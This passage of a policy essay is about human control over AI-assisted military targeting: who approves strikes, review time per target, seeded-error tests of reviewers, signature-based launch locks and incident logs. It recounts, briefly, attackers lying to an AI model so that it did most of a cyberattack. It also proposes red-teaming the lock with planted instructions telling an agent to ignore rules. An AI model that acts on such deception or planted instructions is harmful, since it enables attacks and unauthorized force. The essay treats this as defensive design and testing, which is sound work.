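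Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to predict what a system will do much more than they need it to explain itself. He compares such systems to animals in combat roles. A dog's handler can learn when the dog is likely to be wrong, even though the dog can't explain its behaviour. Explanations can also mislead. In one case he cites, an image model's map of the features that supported labelling a picture a husky was almost identical to its map for labelling the picture a flute.

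Wood's argument works well for a missile-defence gun whose crew has trained with it for years. But he assumed that systems do not keep learning while in use. An agent that remembers past cases, or a language model that its supplier replaces every few months, gives its users less chance to learn how it behaves.

### How a model differs from a human analyst

Commanders can question an analyst. In The Cove's example, the commander asked the allied intelligence cell a question, and someone there could have admitted that they had only seen the target from behind. Commanders can also question a language model, but its answer may not describe what actually produced the recommendation. This is true of people to some extent, and another War on the Rocks article cites psychological research showing that humans explain their own decisions less well than they think.

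Staff can also test tracking directly by checking which facts a model's recommendation depends on. They can remove one phone record from a file, run the model again and see whether it still flags the same man. They can repeat this with every record, and earlier answers will not affect later ones unless someone has given the model a memory. This would not work with an analyst, who would remember the earlier answers. The test requires time and access to the system, which an approver with ninety seconds to decide does not have.

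The difference in accountability is larger. An analyst knows that hiding evidence can lead to losing a job or facing a court. A model can't be held accountable, so a person has to be accountable for its mistakes. The Minab strike points to the danger that nobody is accountable for target selection if the analysts assume that the software will warn them about bad data and the supplier assumes that the analysts have checked it. A military could solve this by making a named officer accountable for each model, provided the officer understands the model and can take it out of service.

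A single model's errors can also be more concentrated than those of many analysts. Suppose 50 analysts each review 20 trucks, and one of them mistakes a certain kind of water tanker for a rocket launcher. If 20 of the 1,000 trucks are tankers of that kind, this analyst will probably see one at most. A single model that makes the same mistake would review all 1,000 trucks and get all 20 tankers wrong. The total number of errors might be similar, because the other analysts would make other mistakes, but the model's errors would all fall on people who drive that kind of tanker.

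A repeated error is hard to find but easier to correct once found, because engineers can fix the model for every unit at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that operators cannot reliably notice in real time when a model is wrong in an unfamiliar environment. There may also be fewer people to notice, because the staff reduction that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute to Maven removes 1,980 people who might recognize a water tanker.

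Officers who rely on a model lose control when they cannot find out what its recommendation depends on, nobody is accountable for the model, and nobody checks whether it keeps making the same mistake. Reliance alone is not a loss of control, because human organizations repeat errors too, as the failed reviews of the Minab school building show.

### The proposed moratorium

Human Rights Watch does not think armed forces currently meet such conditions. In June 2026, it joined Stop Killer Robots, which it co-founded, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system, including generative AI such as language models, "as the basis for targeting decisions". Both groups also want governments to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians.

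The briefing is about software that supports decisions, since Human Rights Watch is seeking a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. It argues that armed forces are using such software before they have tested it properly, which turns the battlefield into a testing ground. The moratorium would last until governments had taken steps to:

- keep unreliable data, and data gathered in violation of human rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force;
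- ensure meaningful human control, with a speed and scale of operations that users' minds can cope with;
- ensure that people always make informed, considered decisions about life and death, so that approval does not become automatic in practice;
- require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and to be open about their uses and effects.

The scope of the moratorium depends largely on how the words "as the basis for" are read. If an image model draws a box around a truck and an analyst then studies the footage, it is unclear whether the model was the basis for the decision. Read broadly, the moratorium would stop much of what Maven does. But an army could carry on as before under a narrow reading by pointing out that an officer had also looked at other evidence.

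It is also unclear when the moratorium would end, because the steps include no error rate, minimum review time, or body to decide whether a government has met them. Wood would probably object to requiring explanations from a system that its users can already predict well. The demand for disclosure is more practical because it would give outsiders the error rates and review times they need to judge whether a longer ban is justified, though it would not stop any strikes.

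### Three ways to approve a strike

#### Checking the original footage

An officer who receives a recommendation to attack the truck and watches the drone video for four minutes has a real chance of catching model errors that a person would not make. If the "launch tube" is an irrigation pipe, the officer may well notice, so the decision can depend on the fact that matters most. An officer who knows the model's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for the strike meets the tracing condition too.

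But somebody or something chose those four minutes. If the drone filmed for six hours and an agent picked the clip, the officer may never see the children who climbed into the back of the truck in the second hour. The officer is in control only if they can get the rest of the recording, have enough time to look through it, and are allowed to wait. Even the full recording may show that the truck carries a launcher without showing who is asleep in the house beside it.

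#### Reading only a summary

Now suppose the officer sees only three lines of text: the truck matches a known launcher, it left a military base at 2 a.m., and there are no civilians within 100 metres. If the model had mistaken a farmer's truck for a launcher, the text would look the same. The officer might notice that something makes no sense, as Petrov did in 1983, but otherwise has no way to find the error.

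The officer can still make one important judgment, which is whether the expected deaths are acceptable. If the summary had estimated three civilian deaths, the officer could decide that was too many. That would give the officer some control over the moral choice, but almost none over whether the facts behind it were true.

A well-tested model might get those facts right very reliably. The strike could then still be under human control, but most of that control would lie with the people who tested the model and decided where the military could use it. The record of the strike should name them, because naming only the officer who read three lines of text would misrepresent who was in control.

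#### Approving 100 targets at once

An officer who approves a list of 100 people with one click could have looked at each of them first, but that would take almost 17 hours at ten minutes per person, or 33 minutes at the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. An officer who finishes in five minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each person.

A spot check gives limited protection. If 10 of the 100 names are wrong and the officer checks 10 at random, the officer has about a one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes. If the officer finds only one and deletes it, nine wrong names remain. The check protects those nine people only if finding one mistake leads to a review of the whole list.

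The power to refuse is weak if the officer must accept or reject the list as a whole. If 10 of the 100 people on it are not lawful targets, rejecting the list to save them means giving up the other 90, and few superiors would welcome that. An officer who can strike out individual names has more control, but only over the names they had time to examine.

A single approval of a list of human targets may be acceptable if other officers have already checked every name against the original evidence, because those officers exercise control. Without those checks, approving the list is harder to defend than ordering an attack on any radar in a valley. The commander who gives that order cannot know which radars will appear, but the officer with the list already has every name. If nobody has examined the evidence against each person, it is because the military did not assign enough people or allow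 enough time.

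## Setting up and testing the human decision

Long before a strike, someone designs the step at which a person approves it, deciding who is asked, what appears on the screen, how long the answer may take and what happens if the answer is no. The commander with ninety seconds had no such design to rely on. Published Australian doctrine had not settled which standard applied to a recommendation from an ally's model, so the commander improvised a procedure, and The Cove attributes its success to luck.

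### Who may authorize

Before an operation starts, an armed force should name the person who may approve each kind of strike. Investigators then know whom to question, and nobody on the staff can assume that someone else has decided. A Senate bill published by GovInfo, separate from the defence bill, defines the "designated commander" for an autonomous weapon as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over it. This definition identifies one answerable person, but that officer is probably too senior to look at individual targets.

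For daily strikes, raising the required rank with the stakes makes more sense. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let software decide routine, low-risk matters alone, require supervision for riskier ones, and limit software to a supporting role in the most dangerous, including the use of autonomous weapons. A targeting staff needs further levels of approval within that last group. For example, a captain might approve a strike on an isolated launcher, but if anyone lives nearby, a colonel would decide. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, add that ambiguous cases should go to a higher level automatically, so that a busy officer cannot treat a doubtful case as clear.

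If the colonel needs 20 minutes to answer a referral, the launcher may be gone by then, so the staff will be tempted to avoid asking. An auditor can look for signs of this in the harm estimates. If strikes expected to kill more than five civilians must go to the colonel, and unusually many estimates are exactly five, the staff is probably working around the rule. Approvals made from an officer's account while the officer was asleep are a more obvious sign.

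Allied operations are harder because partners may apply different standards. The Australian commander asked the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The Cove article proposes that the defence department publish a matrix covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of operation and three roles for AI. The department would have to write a standard for each of the 45 combinations, since the article doesn't supply any. That would be slow, but staff could then look up the right standard in seconds during a strike.

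### What the approver must see

Nobody can read a full evidence file in ninety seconds, so the designer has to choose what comes first. Under one of The Cove's suggested procedures, the operator says aloud the recommendation, its confidence score, which model produced it and where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each by name before authorizing the strike. This might take ten seconds, and it makes a warning hard to overlook. But a crew can learn to recite the four items without thinking, and the commander can't tell from hearing "0.94" whether the model is calibrated.

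The legal adviser would get a script of five questions:

- Is the target lawful on the evidence the staff holds independently of the AI?
- Is the expected civilian harm still proportionate?
- Where did the recommendation come from, and does it carry any warnings?
- Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever standard the ally's software reflects?
- What would the adviser ask with ten more seconds?

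The question about independent evidence is the most useful, because an honest "no" shows that the whole case rests on the model. But the adviser has only thirty seconds for all five questions, or six seconds each, so the script can work only if the staff has prepared the answers beforehand.

A designer can also show the approver the drone footage first, ask what it shows, and only then reveal the model's label. Participants in several of the experiments on automation bias answered first in this way, and many still changed their answers, so this order doesn't eliminate the bias. But it gives the approver an earlier judgment to defend and leaves a record of that judgment. It might add a minute per target. The arrangement has failed if approvers seldom open the footage, or if their first answers always match a label they supposedly haven't seen.

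The Cove would also have staff flag recommendations from models that were recently updated or trained on doubtful data. The flag would require more documentation and perhaps a review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. That seems too weak for some problems. Before the Minab strike, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Such a warning should block approval until a named person has rechecked the target, even though some lawful targets will escape during the check.

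### How long the review may take

At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A headquarters can test this by calculating how much time its reviewers have for each target. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers are always on duty. The reviewers have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day in total, or 14.4 minutes for each nomination. If two people review each nomination independently, each review gets 7.2 minutes.

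| Arrangement with ten reviewers on duty | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
| One review of each of 1,000 daily nominations | 14.4 |
| Two independent reviews of each | 7.2 |
| A second review for only one nomination in five | 12.0 |
| Two reviews of each, with a quarter of the time lost to breaks and handovers | 5.4 |
| Two reviews of each when 100 nominations arrive in one hour | 3.0 |

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 42 people if each works five eight-hour shifts a week. A daily average is a poor guide because the same staff has less than half as long for each target during a busy hour, as the last row shows. Busy hours may also be when the fighting is heaviest and mistakes are easiest to make.

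The calculation also works in reverse. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers can handle 480 nominations a day, and a headquarters that wants to process 1,000 needs 21 reviewers on duty. If each review takes 20 seconds, the same ten could approve 43,200 a day. Outsiders who know the size of a staff and the number of targets it approved can estimate the most time the staff could have spent on each target, on average.

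A fixed minimum review time stops superiors from shortening reviews whenever they want more targets. But some targets will escape during the review, and a bored officer can wait out the minimum without examining the evidence. If officers do this, review times will cluster just above the minimum. A cap on the number of nominations each reviewer receives is harder to evade, because working faster doesn't let the officer review more of them.

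The designer must also decide what happens when nobody answers in time. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that a system should pause before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorization arrives. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link or overwhelming reviewers with decoys. On a ship under missile attack, such a pause could be fatal, which is why crews authorize automatic fire in advance. In a planned strike, a missed deadline usually means only a lost opportunity. A rise in expired requests is a sign that there are too few reviewers, and a headquarters that responds by making approval the default removes the human decision.

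### Refusing without a penalty

The Cove's article ends by reminding readers that courage and integrity are values of the Australian forces and telling them, "You can say no." Officers can, but a safeguard that depends on courage will fail with some of them, so refusing should take no more clicks or explanation than approving. Officers should also have a third answer, "I can't tell", that sends the file back for more evidence. Superiors should not count approvals when they evaluate anyone.

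A refusal must also change what happens. Liu and Xu give the example of a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis. The system must let the doctor correct it and must then use the correction. A targeting system can violate this principle without anyone overruling an officer. Suppose each officer has an 80% chance of refusing a particular wrong target, and the software nominates it again on every shift. The chance that five officers in a row will refuse it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the target will probably be on the strike list within five shifts, or about two days. A refused target should come back only with new evidence, and the file should record the earlier refusal.

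Some refusals will be mistakes, and a launcher that an officer wrongly spares may kill people. Superiors therefore need to review refusals, but they should judge both refusals and approvals by what the officer knew at the time. If refusals stop after one officer is reprimanded, other officers have probably concluded that they will be punished for refusing. An auditor can also look for targets that one shift refused and the next approved without any new information in the file.

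### A second, independent decision

The Cove suggests requiring a second officer to approve an AI-recommended strike when it exceeds a set threshold, such as a high probability of civilian harm, or when the recommendation comes from an ally. Each unit would specify the second officer's rank and the longest acceptable delay.

If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of a model's errors, both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%. But if the same ten people do all the reviewing, each has half as long for each review. If the rush reduces each reviewer's detection rate to 40%, the pair catches 64%, hardly more than one unhurried reviewer. If each catches less than about 37%, the pair does worse than one unhurried reviewer. With a small staff, it is probably better to reserve the second review for the most dangerous strikes, as in the table's 12-minute arrangement.

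The second officer must work from the original evidence and must not see the first officer's answer. Otherwise the first approval becomes one more piece of advice to follow. If the first officer catches 60% of errors and the second catches only 5% of those the first missed, the pair catches 62%, and the headquarters uses twice the staff time for a gain of two percentage points.

Letting either officer stop a strike also spares more lawful targets. If each independently rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, the pair rejects nearly 10%. A third officer could settle disagreements but would add delay.

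A second approval that arrives seconds after the first suggests that the officers didn't decide separately. Even officers who decide separately may miss the same errors, which a test with known errors can reveal. If each officer misses 20 of the 50 errors in the test, and their mistakes are independent, about eight errors should get past both of them. If 16 do, the officers have the same blind spots, perhaps because they had the same training, and a second reviewer from a different background would help more.

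### Keeping model output away from the trigger

These measures are of little use if software can launch the weapon without human authorization. Wei and Shu list four properties that keep people in authority: they can reject a model's output, they can trace its source, difficult cases go to more senior people, and the output cannot itself trigger force. Their paper is a conceptual argument, mainly about keeping suppliers from controlling military decisions, and it reports no tests.

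Oktenli explains why the barrier should be outside the model. In November 2025, an AI developer disclosed that attackers had persuaded its model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work in a cyberattack on about 30 organizations. The attackers got past the model's restraint by lying to it, and a barrier that never reads the model's inputs cannot be fooled that way.

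One way to build such a lock uses digital signatures, which are codes that fit only the exact message someone signed:

1. The model writes its recommendation to a file. It has no connection to the launcher.
2. A separate device shows the officer the target, the weapon, the location and the time when the authorization will expire.
3. The officer approves with a personal key, and the device signs that order.
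4. The launcher checks the signature, the details and the time before it accepts the order. If any software has changed the coordinates since the officer signed, the signature no longer fits and the launcher does nothing.

The checks would take well under a second. Their main drawback is that a lost key or a jammed link stops a legitimate strike. Nuclear forces already accept this risk by using coded locks.

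A valid signature proves that someone used the officer's key, not that the officer thought about the target. Staff under pressure might share keys or write a program that signs everything. Oktenli also warns that harm can build up through steps that each look innocent. An agent might move a drone, redirect a sensor and open a file, all with permission, and leave the officer with only one target to consider. He proposes that the system consider the whole sequence before choosing whether to act, hand over to a person, hold or abort. It could collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's explicit authorization.

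Engineers should test the lock by attacking it. They can send orders with a missing signature, an expired signature or altered coordinates, and they can plant instructions for an AI agent to ignore the rules. One unauthorized launch means the design has failed, however many other attempts it blocked.

The June text of the U.S. Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to issue binding security standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027. The standards would cover which actions agents may take, who can change those permissions and how to contain "unauthorized action by an agent". The provision is about computer security in general and does not mention strikes, but a program office could use the standards to block an agent's access to a launcher.

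### The case against last-minute overrides

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks human judgment should not be concentrated in the moment before a strike. In another article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that last-minute overrides are the least reliable way to fix an AI system's errors in combat, because people are short of time, poorly informed and under stress.

In Santoro's main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and little else is known. When one appears, a soldier has to judge it by its movements, its timing and how close it is to known dangers. He argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition shaped by fatigue and fear. Some people object that every battle is too different for a model to learn from past ones. He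 replies that a new situation is new to the soldier as well.

Santoro also points out that any rule for attacking vans trades missed threats against dead civilians. Suppose one officer fires when a van is 60% likely to be hostile and another waits for 90%. Whether the people in a van rated at 70% are killed then depends on which officer is on duty. Santoro thinks political and military leaders should instead set one standard when the system is designed. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of engagements, rather than second-guess individual targets.

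The argument for a consistent standard is convincing, but the one against individual review is weaker because it assumes an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses". An operator who can phone nearby troops or send the drone back for another look can get more. Even with the same picture, a reviewer might notice that a model has mistaken an irrigation pipe for a launch tube.

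Monitoring for general failure also catches problems only after some irreversible actions have been taken. Suppose a software update raises the share of wrong strikes from 2% to 6%. At 100 strikes a day, the system makes four more wrong strikes every day until somebody notices. Monitoring can quickly detect a change in how many targets the system attacks, but it may take weeks to learn which strikes were wrong.

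Like Santoro, Oktenli prefers limits that engineers build in beforehand, but he still requires explicit human authorization for strikes that risk irreversible harm. The two approaches are fairly compatible, because leaders can set the target types, areas and acceptable risk in advance, and a reviewer can still examine each target within those limits. Whether that review is worth the delay depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If officers with ninety seconds catch 5% of errors, Santoro is right about those officers, and the military should move them to an earlier stage where they have time to look, but if they catch 60%, removing them would lead to more deaths.

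### Testing the reviewers

A headquarters can't show that its reviewers are doing their job by citing a 98% approval rate. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 strikes and 20 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves the other 980. A reviewer who rejects 20 at random also approves 980, but on average catches fewer than one of the wrong strikes and approves the rest of them.

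Testers can distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who rejects recommendations at random by seeding errors, which means placing known wrong recommendations among real ones. Airports use a similar method, inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. With 50 seeded errors, the perfect reviewer would catch all 50, while a reviewer who rejects 2% of recommendations at random would catch about one.

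#### Reading the result

Suppose a group of reviewers catches 30 of the 50. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, but luck affects the score. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 46% to 72%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, the formula linking detection to wrong strikes gives about eight wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations, with a range of six to 11 across the interval.

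Seeding more errors narrows the range. If the reviewers caught 120 of 200, the interval would be about 53% to 67%. A small test is also a poor measure of individual reviewers. Fifty errors divided equally among ten reviewers is only five each. A reviewer who catches three of five could have a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%, so it would be unfair to discipline someone on that evidence.

Testers also need to include recommendations they know are correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. If a group catches 60% of the seeded errors and rejects only 10 of 200 correct recommendations (5%), it is clearly telling the two apart.

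#### Making the test realistic

An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 30 catches consist of 18 out of 20 misidentified vehicles, 10 out of 15 decoys and 2 out of 15 buildings with out-of-date records. These reviewers are good at recognizing vehicles but would probably have missed the school in Minab. The seeded errors should therefore resemble real errors in the model's output and its databases. Some should be cases where the software fails to raise a warning, since people also make errors of omission.

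The errors should also be rare. If testers put 50 of them into 200 recommendations, a quarter will be wrong, and the reviewers will soon start looking for traps. To include 50 errors at a more realistic rate of one in 100, the testers need 5,000 recommendations, or five days' work for the headquarters that handles 1,000 a day. Many commanders won't want to give up five days, but a shorter test would probably make the reviewers look better than they are.

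Exercises are the safest place to test reviewers with false targets. In a live queue, an approved false target could lead to a real strike unless something outside the reviewers' control blocked it. Reviewers might also approve a doubtful real target because they took it for a test. The exercise should use the same screens, shifts and workload as the real job, because a rested officer with one file at a time will do better than the same officer at 4 a.m. with a long queue.

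#### Other measures

Testers can measure deference more directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence but opposite recommendations from the model. If 80% approve the strike in the group shown a recommendation for it, and 30% approve in the group shown a recommendation against it, the recommendation alone changed the decision for about half the reviewers. Testers don't have to agree on the right answer to use this method, so it also works for judgments such as whether the expected harm is excessive.

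They can also compare detection rates at the start and end of a shift, or between reviewers who opened the original footage and those who read only the summary. A result is valid only for the model version the reviewers used. The Cove raises the question of whether decision-support software needs a fresh legal review when its supplier updates or replaces the model. An update or replacement should also trigger a new test of the reviewers, because the new model will make mistakes they haven't learned to expect.

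### Records, reviews after strikes and a shared log

An investigator can judge a decision only if someone recorded what the officer knew at the time. Wei and Shu's log would include the model and its version, the prompts, the limits on what it could use, any rules it triggered, what people did and what happened afterwards. This covers the model well, but the log should also record which evidence the officer opened and for how long, any answer the officer gave before the model's label appeared, and a one-sentence explanation of the decision. If each explanation takes 30 seconds, 1,000 explanations take 500 minutes, or about 3.5% of the time that ten reviewers have in a 24-hour day.

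Officers can fill in explanations carelessly or after the event, so the software should record the time of each entry and keep earlier versions. Identical explanations on dozens of files are a warning sign of carelessness.

A military also needs records of what people knew to distinguish honest mistakes from negligence. Military justice already makes this distinction for soldiers, and Santoro would extend it to the people who design, buy and test AI systems. An engineer who followed the established tests and missed a fault has done something less serious than one who knew about the fault and ignored it.

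The Cove proposes a review record for AI-derived strikes that names the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any flag on the training data. Higher headquarters would combine these records and use them to revise doctrine. Reviewing all these strikes is better than investigating only disasters, because it shows what normal decisions look like. A full investigation of every strike would take too many people, but a random sample can find common problems. If 5% of strikes are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

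Reviewers should also follow up on refused targets. These are often easier to check than targets that were struck because the building is still standing, and another week of observation may show who uses it. If most refused targets turn out to be military, the officers are too cautious or the evidence they see is poor.

#### The proposed incident repository

Some faults are too rare for one unit to recognize as a pattern. If 20 headquarters each caught the water-tanker mistake once a month, each might dismiss it as an oddity, but a shared log would show 20 identical errors a month. This is the best argument for the Senate committee's proposed repository, which the Arms Control Association described as covering near misses as well as failures. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes the committee calling the repository "centralized".

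Its usefulness would depend on what counts as a near miss. In the headquarters with 1,000 nominations a day, a 2% error rate and a 60% detection rate, reviewers would catch 12 wrong recommendations every day. If all of these counted as near misses, the software would have to file most reports automatically, but without any of them the repository would lose its best source of information about the model's mistakes. A log of *system* failures might also leave out cases like the Vincennes, in which people misread a machine that was working as designed.

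Other proposals overlap with this one. A House subcommittee drafted a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*. Another Senate bill on GovInfo would require notice of events including "unauthorized autonomous action", but it covers only behaviour "not previously disclosed to the Department". If a known fault caused harm again, that clause might therefore not require notice, although the repeat could be the most important thing to report.

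The committees' negotiators may have changed or dropped the repository before the Senate Armed Services Committee released the common text in December. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, judged in July that important gaps remained in proposals by members of Congress to protect civilians. A military can start such a log without a law, but it needs to protect the people who report, because an officer who expects punishment for admitting a near miss will keep quiet. A busy headquarters with an empty log is therefore more worrying than one with a full log, since its officers may not be reporting near misses.

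### A checklist for an auditor

- Choose 20 strikes at random. Find out who authorized each one, whether that person had the authority, and whether they were on duty.
- Divide the reviewers' available minutes by the number of nominations, using the busiest hour as well as the daily average.
- Check how often approvers opened the original evidence, and for how long.
- Trace last month's refusals. Find out whether the targets came back without new evidence and what happened to the officers.
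- Where two people had to decide, confirm that the second could not see the first one's answer.
- Watch engineers try to send the weapon an order without a valid authorization.
- Ask for the detection rate on seeded errors, with its interval, the types of error, the model version and the share of correct recommendations that reviewers rejected.
- Reconstruct one decision from the log alone, without asking anyone who was there.
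- Confirm that somebody investigates a sample of ordinary strikes as well as the disasters.
- Read the latest near-miss reports. If there are none, ask the reviewers privately why not.
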